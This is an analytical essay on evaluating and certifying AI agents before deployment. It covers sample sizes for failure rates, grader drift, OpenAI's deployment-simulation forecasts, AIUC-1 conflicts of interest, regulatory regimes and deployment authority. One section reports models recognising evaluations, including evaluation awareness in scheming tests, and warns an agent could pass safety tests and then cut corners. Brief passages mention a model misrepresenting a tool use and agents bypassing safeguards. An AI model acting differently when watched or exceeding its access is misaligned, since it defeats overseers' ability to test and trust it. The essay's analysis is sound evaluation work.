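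The exam consisted of conversations, which can't reveal whether anyone would notice a failure at night. It therefore had little chance of showing what a Governance score adds, so its results don't show that Governance is worthless.

A random ranking would separate the four passes from the eight failures only once in 495 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But the trial was an easy test of the index, because someone who knew only each agent's model and material could have predicted all 12 results without running any tests. All six configurations with thin material failed, as did the other two with the weak model, and the remaining four passed.

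A release gate has the harder task of choosing among agents that all look fairly good. Only six configurations in the trial avoided a hard block. The index rated three of them "Ready with caveats", and two of those failed the exam. It rated the other three "Ready", and all three passed, but with so few results, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate among "Ready" agents is 63%.

The score and the exam result also came from the same testing software. Bousetouane used different traps in the two rounds, so the index wasn't predicting results it had already counted. But if the model that graded the conversations tended to miss a certain kind of mistake, it would have missed it in both rounds. The trial measured how well results on one set of traps predict results on another, and nobody measured failure in production.

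Bousetouane also ran the same configurations through another 10,000 turns and found defects in 41.79% of those turns. Bousetouane warns against reading this as an expected production failure rate, because the traps are designed to cause failures.

### How many tests a claim needs

Even a perfect exam would have said little about how often an agent fails, because it had only 10 turns. If an agent gets through n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies:

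(1 − p)^n = 0.05

An agent that fails 26% of the time will pass 10 tests in a row about once in 20 attempts. For larger numbers of tests, the failure rate that gives an agent the same chance of passing them all is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
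| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The retailer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that its refund agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests. If one test fails, the retailer needs about 4,700 in total. The 375 test cases in the READY study were enough to check a target of 76%, but a system that passed all 375 could still fail 0.8% of the time.

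A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the retailer would accept. It would still have a 78% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests and being rejected. A bigger test that tolerates a few failures would reject fewer good agents, but it costs more.

The arithmetic is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the retailer takes 300 old requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 3,000 tests but much less information than 3,000 customers would give it. Turns within one conversation aren't independent either, because an agent that misunderstands a customer at the start will probably still be wrong three turns later. Bousetouane's 10,000 turns came from 1,000 sessions, so they provide less evidence than 10,000 separate conversations would.

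### Repeated attempts at the same task

A result can also depend on which attempt the tester recorded. Language models' output is partly random, so an agent may approve a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues call agreement between repeated attempts at the same task "outcome consistency" and warn that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. Many evaluators can't measure it because they run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes this practice and adds that researchers too rarely report how many runs a figure is based on.

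*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Software played the customer, and automatic checks compared the final database with the required result. An agent failed the task if it changed the wrong record or made any extra changes.

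| Model | Success rate on a single attempt | Tasks it got right all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is 9 points on a single attempt and 30 points when all 20 attempts must succeed. An organization that ran each task only once would badly underestimate the difference.

Opus 5's drop from 66.50% to 47.53% is much smaller than chance alone would produce. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, Opus 5 would have got only 0.03% of the tasks right 20 times in a row. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also points out that the results of repeated attempts are often not independent. An organization that uses Opus 5 can look for the kinds of task that cause trouble and keep them with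 its staff, which makes it easier to supervise than an agent that fails unpredictably on ordinary requests.

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.35% of the tasks, so a vendor could honestly show a customer a successful run of any of those tasks. But the retailer needs the agent to process each refund correctly on the first attempt.

Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after a series of valid actions. A retailer that monitors only error messages would miss these failures in production. The simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their goals, so the success rates don't measure how the agents would handle fraud.

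### Faults in the measurement

A change of graders, whether people or models, can shift a test score as much as a change in the agent. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews between March and August 2026. One reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague. The average score therefore stayed almost flat, even though the agent had improved. After adjustment for who did the scoring, its score rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

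A release gate with a fixed threshold would have become harder to pass because the firm had hired a new grader. Updating the language model that grades a company's tests can have the same effect. Model graders may also be less consistent than human ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a maintenance benchmark on which model graders reached an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for human experts on the same cases.

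A checklist can also fail to cover a problem that occurs. Micro1's reviewers scored interviews from a pre-release version on nine technical qualities, such as delays and frozen video, and gave an overall impression out of 10. In the spring of 2026, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the combined technical score hardly changed. The reviewers had noticed a problem that wasn't on the checklist, and a gate that used only the technical score would have let it through. The problem never reached the production version, but the records don't show whether the reviews were the reason.

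In April the firm released a new version whose technical score was 0.20 standard deviations higher than before, but the share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito caution that the comparison covers only four batches of interviews, and that a fault in the recording software may have caused some of the apparent failures.

### The software around the model

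Every score applies to a language model together with the software and instructions around it. In Bousetouane's 10,000-turn test, the middling model produced defects in 49.79% of turns with the thin material and 0.54% with the full material. A customer who knew only the model's name could not tell which rate to expect.

Patel and colleagues describe a similar difference on ten industrial maintenance scenarios. Agents built on Llama-4-Maverick-17B were 50 to 68% accurate with a simple document search and about 90% accurate with a tool that searched in several steps. The multi-step tool took roughly two minutes per answer, compared with 20 seconds or less for the simple search. A vendor could benchmark the model with the slower tool and install the same model with the faster one.

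The retailer should therefore test the agent it intends to run, with its own instructions, limits and payment tool. Even then, the test environment may differ from production. For example, a simulated payment tool might always respond immediately, while the real one sometimes times out after the money has moved.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a direct comparison between pre-release tests and production. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate in production. After the release,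 they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

OpenAI's more traditional tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 comparisons, about as often as a coin toss would. Forecasts from ordinary conversations got 12 of the 13 right. Difficult prompts are good for finding out what can go wrong, but trap-based scores like ProofAgent's may be a poor guide to whether it will happen more or less often than before.

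Forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but not to show that a refund agent with a forecast of 1 wrong decision in 1,500 meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The forecasts were also not clearly better than a simple baseline. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared them with the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would remain as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Its advantage was in the categories where the rate changed a lot. An organization that already runs an agent should compare any readiness score with this assumption, because a score adds little if it predicts the next version's failures no better than the current version's failure rate does.

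The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the test and production systems, not from changes in what people asked. If the systems had matched exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues had full access to OpenAI's systems and still didn't reproduce them exactly in their tests, so a retailer that tests a vendor's agent should expect some mismatch too.

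These forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not agents that work for businesses. Each forecast concerns a single reply, whereas a refund agent may take ten actions that each change what happens next. The researchers also simulated tools for agents that write software inside OpenAI. When the simulator had enough information about the original work, another model could identify the real run only about half the time. This shows that a tool-using agent can be tested realistically, but not yet that such a test predicts failure rates as well as the chat version does.

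### Tests that models can recognize

A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated conversations built from real ones.

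The cues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. In tests for scheming, though, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The researchers also judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

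An agent's ability to recognize a test matters most for failures that a readiness test should catch, such as taking shortcuts when nobody seems to be checking. Such an agent could pass a safety test and then take shortcuts with real customers. Recognizing the test makes no difference if the agent lacks the skill to calculate a refund, because it will get the refund wrong either way. The retailer can reduce the risk by testing with real past requests, with the names changed, instead of invented customers with order numbers like 12345.

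### Rare actions outside the task

Some of the worst failures have little to do with the assigned task. An agent might access a system it was never supposed to use, or change another customer's record to get past an obstacle. If this happens once in a million requests, a retailer with 10,000 requests a day will see it three or four times a year. The retailer would need about 3 million ordinary tests without a failure to rule out that rate. At 10 cents a test, that would cost $300,000 for each version of the agent.

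Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky situations and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for it. Suppose a retailer's agent fails once in a million conversations, and only when a customer asks to change bank details, which happens in 1% of conversations. The failure rate among those requests is then 1 in 10,000, and about 30,000 tests of them would have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. This works only if the retailer knows which situations are risky, and an action outside the agent's task is, almost by definition, one that its designers didn't plan for.

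Old conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a tool that no earlier version had, and Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't reassure anyone about such large changes.

### Live results from customer-service agents

Many companies don't know whether their tests predict anything. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% reported low confidence in whether updates to the underlying model improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

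Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, has published some of the best evidence from companies that check whether test scores predict results in production. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between test scores and two results with real customers: the share who would recommend the service minus the share who wouldn't, and the share of cases that the agent completed without a human (the self-service rate).

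*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones for four versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. For each version, the same model graded 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones on points such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The average scores for simulated and real conversations were highly correlated. But with only four versions, even an identical ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. Because the same model graded both sets, the comparison also shows more about whether the simulated customers resemble real ones than about whether the grades are right.

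The bank then screened 29 configurations of a larger agent, which handles card requests, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the chosen model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points with no significant change in customers' ratings. This is good evidence that a simulation can pick a strong candidate, but we don't know how many of the rejected configurations would have done just as well, because customers never used them.

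Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of failure. A customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will probably recommend the service. The self-service rate is similarly flawed, since an agent can raise it by failing to pass difficult cases to staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually improve satisfaction by sending difficult cases to staff, but this lowers the self-service rate.

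A test can correctly predict a change in what it measures while the result the company cares about stays nearly the same. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a new version of a conversational assistant that offered to connect users to a person less often when engineers replayed old conversations. In a live trial with about 2,700 users, these offers also fell, from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%, but the share of users who reached a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The paper treats this as reassuring because people who needed help still got it, but a company hoping to reduce staff costs would probably have saved little.

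Rankings can also change from one test to another before deployment. Patel and colleagues describe a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, with public scores during the contest and hidden tests at the end. Among 20 teams on the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, though scores fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden tests. Among 13 teams on the execution track, where agents had to carry out the work, the correlation was −0.13. With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have had some predictive value, but it was not a sound basis for choosing an agent.

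In Zhang and Esposito's interviewing study, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, over roughly the same months in which the agent's adjusted score rose. They don't claim that the evaluations caused the improvement. But applicants who file a complaint haven't seen the firm's scoring form, so the agreement between tickets and scores is more persuasive than another test by the same reviewers would be.

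These studies compare specific measurements with specific results, mostly at one company each. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) argues that companies must measure the link between test scores and live results rather than assume it. No published study appears to have done this for a broad readiness score by comparing it with the later failures of agents approved on the basis of that score.

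### What an imperfect test can support

I think a scored gate can be useful without predicting failure rates, as long as it rejects bad agents more often than good ones. Even the ProofAgent trial supports this to some extent, since all six configurations that triggered a hard block failed the exam. If an agent pays a refund on another customer's order during a test, the retailer knows that the agent can do this, and it doesn't need statistics to justify a delay.

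A pass is weaker evidence, but it still makes a version more likely to be sound. Suppose 30 of every 100 versions that the retailer's engineers submit are unsound, and the test catches 80% of these while wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound ones. It would reject 24 unsound versions and 7 sound ones. Of the 69 that pass, 6 would be unsound, or about 9%, down from 30% of those submitted.

Whether 9% is low enough depends on the stakes. If an unsound agent costs nine times what a sound one saves, the break-even point is 10%, as calculated earlier, and the retailer could just about justify releasing everything that passes. But if the test catches only 70% of unsound versions, 9 of the 72 that pass are unsound, or 12.5%, and releasing them all loses money. The retailer can't tell from the score which situation it is in, so it has to know how often agents that passed went on to fail.

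Some companies allow an agent a limited trial after a good test result. At Nubank, a version that passes the simulation becomes eligible for a live comparison with the current one. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar process for customer-service agents, in which a new version must pass two kinds of test before it handles part of the live traffic, while the existing version handles the rest.

The retailer could start by sending the new agent 1% of its requests, or 100 a day, with a limit of $100 per refund. The agent could pay out at most $10,000 a day. After 30 days without a wrong decision, the retailer would have about 3,000 real cases, which is enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Staff would have to check those cases carefully, since customers may not complain about every error.

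The trial would also start to fill the gap in the evidence if the retailer recorded each version's score and its later error rate. Rejected versions never go into production, so the retailer would not see which of them would have performed well. It can estimate this by having some rejected versions draft decisions on live requests without sending them, and comparing the drafts with its clerks' decisions. After a year of releases, it would know roughly how many good versions its threshold had rejected and how many bad ones it had approved.

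## Whether builders and vendors can assess their own agents

A retailer that buys a refund agent has no records of its own to compare with the vendor's scores. When it signs the contract, most of what it knows about the agent comes from the vendor, which loses the sale if the test results are bad.

Assessments differ in who does the testing and in who chooses and pays the assessor:

| Kind of assessment | Who tests the agent | Who chooses and pays |
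|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company that builds or sells it | The same company |
| Paid outside assessment | A separate firm | Usually the vendor |
| Independent assessment | A body that neither seller nor buyer controls | A regulator, or a fund that many companies pay into |

The assessor's independence from the retailer buying the agent matters because the retailer may want the agent to pass as much as the vendor does. The retailer keeps the money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, so an assessor it picked might not treat those refusals as serious.

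### What insiders do better

Insiders have data that outsiders rarely get. OpenAI could forecast its models' misbehavior from about 1.3 million real conversations because it already had them. Few customers would want their conversations sent to an outside firm, and without those conversations the firm would have to invent its test cases.

Engineers also know where their agent is fragile. An engineer who has seen the payment tool time out after sending a refund will test for double refunds, which an outsider working from a standard list of attacks may not think to do.

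Outside assessments are slow, too. The audit firm Schellman says an assessment under AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, typically takes four to eight weeks. A retailer that updates its agent twice a month would release two to four new versions in that time.

How far to trust a self-assessment depends partly on who pays for the agent's mistakes. A retailer that builds its own refund agent loses money on every wrongful payout, so it has a good reason to test honestly, at least for errors that cost it money. A vendor has that reason only if the contract makes it pay for the agent's errors. Even at the retailer, the engineer who runs the tests may care more about the launch date than about next year's losses.

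A self-assessment can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a vendor's agent decides 96% of refund requests correctly, and the retailer wants 97%. On a random set of 500 requests, the agent has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 97% by luck. If the vendor tries five such sets and reports only the best result, the chance that the reported score reaches 97% rises to about 56%. An honest team can inflate its score in a similar way by accident if it looks for faults in the test after a bad result but not after a good one.

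The ProofAgent Index raises a similar problem because a company assessed its own measuring tool. Bousetouane discloses an affiliation with ProofAI LLC and ProofAgent.ai, which develop both the index and the testing software, and says that ProofAI supported the work. The paper understates the AUC for Evaluation alone, which makes the full index look more useful than it was. This may well be an innocent mistake, and readers can catch it because Bousetouane published the underlying scores. Customers could not catch a similar mistake if a vendor published only a total score.

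### AIUC-1

A buyer who doesn't trust a vendor's own tests can ask for an outside certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It aimed to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, Fortune (2025) reported. Its founders had experience in each area. According to AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M*, one was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and another had founded a consumer underwriting business. The third had worked with insurers at McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

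The company's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six domains. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by a firm that sells security testing for AI, describes them roughly as follows:

- Data and privacy: whether the agent can leak or misuse data.
- Security: whether attackers can manipulate the agent or abuse its tools.
- Safety: whether its answers or actions can cause financial or physical harm.
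- Reliability: whether it does its job without inventing facts or giving inconsistent results.
- Accountability: who the agent acts for, what it may do, and what records it leaves.
- Society: wider harms, such as biased decisions.

An auditor reviews the vendor's evidence once a year, and the agent must also pass technical tests every quarter. The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 hostile scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The retailer would learn much less from the vendor's own summary.

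Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, looks at who does what in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Combined with the accounts from Mindgard, Schellman and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the division of work looks like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from other companies and research groups |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
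| Finding gaps before the audit and helping to fix them | AIUC |
| Collecting evidence and writing the audit report | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses |
| Running the technical tests | AIUC, according to Zeltser |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Designing, pricing and selling the linked insurance | AIUC |
| Paying insured claims | A licensed insurer |

AIUC therefore helps vendors prepare for tests that it may run itself and for a certificate that it issues. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC failed many agents, it would sell fewer certificates and less insurance. The audit firm also has a reason to be lenient, because it competes for repeat business from the vendors it audits.

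Some companies also have more than one role. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to achieve the certification, and Mindgard lists it among the companies that contributed technical advice to the standard. Advice from vendors probably makes a standard more practical, but vendors have little reason to suggest requirements that their own products would fail.

Published descriptions of the testing don't fully agree. Mindgard says the accredited auditor is responsible for performing it, whereas Zeltser says AIUC does it. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the Safety controls, while Mindgard says a vendor can't pass that domain without tests against real attacks. A buyer can ask for the test results and the name of whoever produced them.

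### Whether insurance makes the certifier careful

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money too if it certifies a bad agent and the agent causes losses. An episode description for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says the tester has "skin in the game".

The argument has some force. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's failures wants to know how likely they are, while a vendor's usual auditor collects its fee whether or not the agent fails. The policies are also large enough to matter, covering up to $50 million in losses according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

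But AIUC seems to bear only a small part of those losses. Citing media reports, Mindgard says AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. It designs and prices the policies and earns a commission, possibly with an extra payment when claims are low, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Suppose a vendor pays a $200,000 premium. AIUC keeps $30,000 of it and can earn another $10,000 if there are few claims that year. If the agent then causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays the claim and AIUC misses out on the $10,000. AIUC would also risk losing its partner, which could be a much stronger incentive.

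The partner insurer has the most reason to insist on strict tests, but its interests differ from those of the retailer's customers. It can profit from insuring a risky agent by charging more. If it expects claims of $50,000 a year, a premium of $100,000 leaves it a margin even if nobody fixes the agent. It also doesn't pay for losses that never lead to a claim, and a customer who wrongly loses a $60 refund is unlikely to start one.

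Insurance is also a separate purchase, so a vendor can get the certificate without a policy. If that vendor's agent fails, AIUC's reputation suffers but its insurance business loses nothing directly.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that sells a bond usually pays a rating agency to grade how likely the company is to repay, and it can switch to another agency if it expects a better grade. The agencies argued that their reputations kept them honest, because investors would ignore an agency whose ratings were wrong.

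The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, examined the rating agency Moody's in its 2011 report. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. The Commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the drive for market share, and flawed computer models that gave too little weight to a steep nationwide fall in house prices.

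Those figures can't separate the effect of who paid from the effect of bad models. A change at Standard & Poor's in 1974 provides better evidence. Until then it had charged investors for its ratings, but that year it began charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the switch. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

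This is good evidence that a vendor's payments can soften an assessor's judgment, even when the assessor is a separate company with a reputation to protect. It doesn't show how much payments would affect AIUC-1, which has a large technical component. Someone has to choose the attacks and decide what counts as passing and what happens after a failure, even if, according to the podcast description, an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or doesn't. Mindgard found no published rules on how long a vendor has to fix an agent that fails a quarterly test.

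### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a closer precedent for self-assessment. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing employed the people who represented the FAA on the MAX.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had encountered a similar fault in a simulator in 2012. The pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, while federal guidance assumed about four, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test.

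The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. More than a third of those who answered reported possible undue pressure. A vendor's engineer who also signs the readiness report is in a similar position, since a manager who wants the product released can affect the engineer's career.

Pressure explains only part of the failure. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA paid it less attention. Boeing later made the software considerably more powerful, and key FAA certification engineers did not know. They worked for the government and had no reason to favor Boeing, but they relied on Boeing's account of what the system did.

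Congress tightened delegation in 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and the law penalizes supervisors who interfere with them. Lawmakers apparently thought the FAA still needed the manufacturers' knowledge, and the retailer has the same reason to use its vendor's tests.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows most providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, evaluate students or judge whether someone should get a loan. Under Article 43, for most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies, without involving an outside body.

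Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, have a stricter rule. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organization that a member state has approved to do such assessments. The provider can usually choose the body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which often also involves a notified body.

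The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A credit agent is high-risk under the Act, though an ordinary refund agent probably isn't. Bousetouane's paper contains a sample profile of a credit agent that works in the EU, judges creditworthiness, handles personal data and takes consequential actions. The profile lists human oversight as "false". The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so an honest assessor would have to fail this agent. But its provider could carry out the Article 43 assessment alone, so the Act relies on the provider to assess its own agent honestly.

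Illinois has gone further, but with a much smaller group of companies. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

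The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. This is a real change, but each developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework. The law also doesn't cover most companies that build agents on someone else's model, so it doesn't provide the retailer with an audit of its refund agent.

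In September, California enacted a law to regulate auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It requires a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not have interests that would be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. They also may not evaluate controls that they materially designed or put in place.

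That last rule would be awkward for an organization that helps a vendor fix gaps and then tests the fixes. However, the law covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it probably doesn't cover a voluntary AIUC-1 certificate.

Legislators also weakened one of the bill's protections. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the vendor the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement by California.

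A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and models. MLex (2026) connects both laws to policymakers' growing reluctance to let AI companies assess their own safety, after OpenAI's agents bypassed safeguards and entered outside computer systems.

### What independence changes

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests that better incentives can make auditors much more truthful. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of plants, the state instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal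 limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The state changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than readiness, because a second team can return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. But an AI certification scheme could copy the whole arrangement. Vendors would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign an auditor, and someone else would repeat part of the audit.

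The retailer could get some of these benefits without a new institution. It could ask its vendor for every test transcript and have its own clerks regrade 60 chosen at random. If the vendor had wrongly marked 5% of the cases as successes, the clerks would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Regrading would take three hours at three minutes per transcript. The retailer could also supply the test requests itself and keep them secret until the test, to stop the vendor from choosing the best of five test sets.

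An independent assessor does not make up for a weak test. In 2006, an incorruptible rating agency that used the same models as its competitors would still have underestimated the danger of a national fall in house prices. Similarly, an independent auditor who tests against an outdated list of attacks could pass an agent that fails in production.

Even an independent assessor may assess only what the vendor submits. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools, data and setting. Suppose the vendor gets a version certified that reads orders and drafts replies, and the retailer buys the same product with a payment tool attached. The certificate could be accurate even though nobody had assessed the payment tool.

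California's law offers a partial remedy for the audits it covers. The auditor's report must state the audit's scope and list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any important gaps in access or evidence. A buyer of any agent could ask for the same list. Zeltser recommends checking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the payment tool isn't on the list, the retailer has to test it or keep it disconnected.

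## Who should hold the authority to deploy

Even if the retailer runs its own tests on the vendor's payment tool and is happy with the results, somebody still has to decide whether to connect it. At least eight candidates could make that decision, and they differ in what they know, what they stand to lose and whether they can refuse.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it loses if the agent fails | Can it refuse? | Who answers for the harm? |
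|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the agent | The agent's faults and fragile parts | Time and reputation, but rarely money | Yes, unless a manager overrules it | Its employer |
| Business owner, such as the head of customer operations | The workflow, its costs and the alternatives | Part of its budget, and perhaps a job | Yes, but it gives up the savings | The owner inside the company, and the company outside it |
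| Independent risk function | Past failures across the company | Its reputation for catching problems | Only if company rules give it a veto | The company |
| Senior official | A summary of the evidence, and the organization's other needs | A career | Yes, and it can pay for repairs | The official, by name |
| Board | The company's total exposure, but little about one agent | Shareholders' confidence | Yes, but it meets only a few times a year | The directors, for their oversight |
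| Regulator | Failures across an industry | Public trust | Yes, if the law gives it that power | Usually still the company |
| Insurer | Claims from many clients | Money, up to the policy limit | It can refuse cover, but the company can go ahead without it | The company, though the insurer pays covered claims |
| Automatic gate | Only what its designers chose to measure | Nothing | Yes, and very reliably | Whoever set the rule |

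Engineers know the most about the agent's faults, so any of them should be able to stop a release without asking a committee. But they don't see the clerks' wages or the customers' complaints, so they are a poor choice to start a release on their own.

The business owner and the risk function tend to make opposite mistakes. In the earlier example, a sound agent saves $1,000 a day and an unsound one costs $9,000. If the chance that the agent is unsound is 3%, releasing it gains $700 a day on average, but a risk officer who would be blamed for a failure and get no credit for savings may still refuse. If the chance is 20%, releasing it loses $1,000 a day on average, but a head of customer operations whose bonus depends on this year's wage bill may approve it.

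The retailer could let the business owner decide whether to deploy the agent, let the risk function block deployment, and send disagreements to a senior official responsible for both the savings and the losses. That official would resemble the authorizing official in the US federal process. The board would set the largest loss the company will accept, and an automatic gate would apply the signed rules to routine updates.

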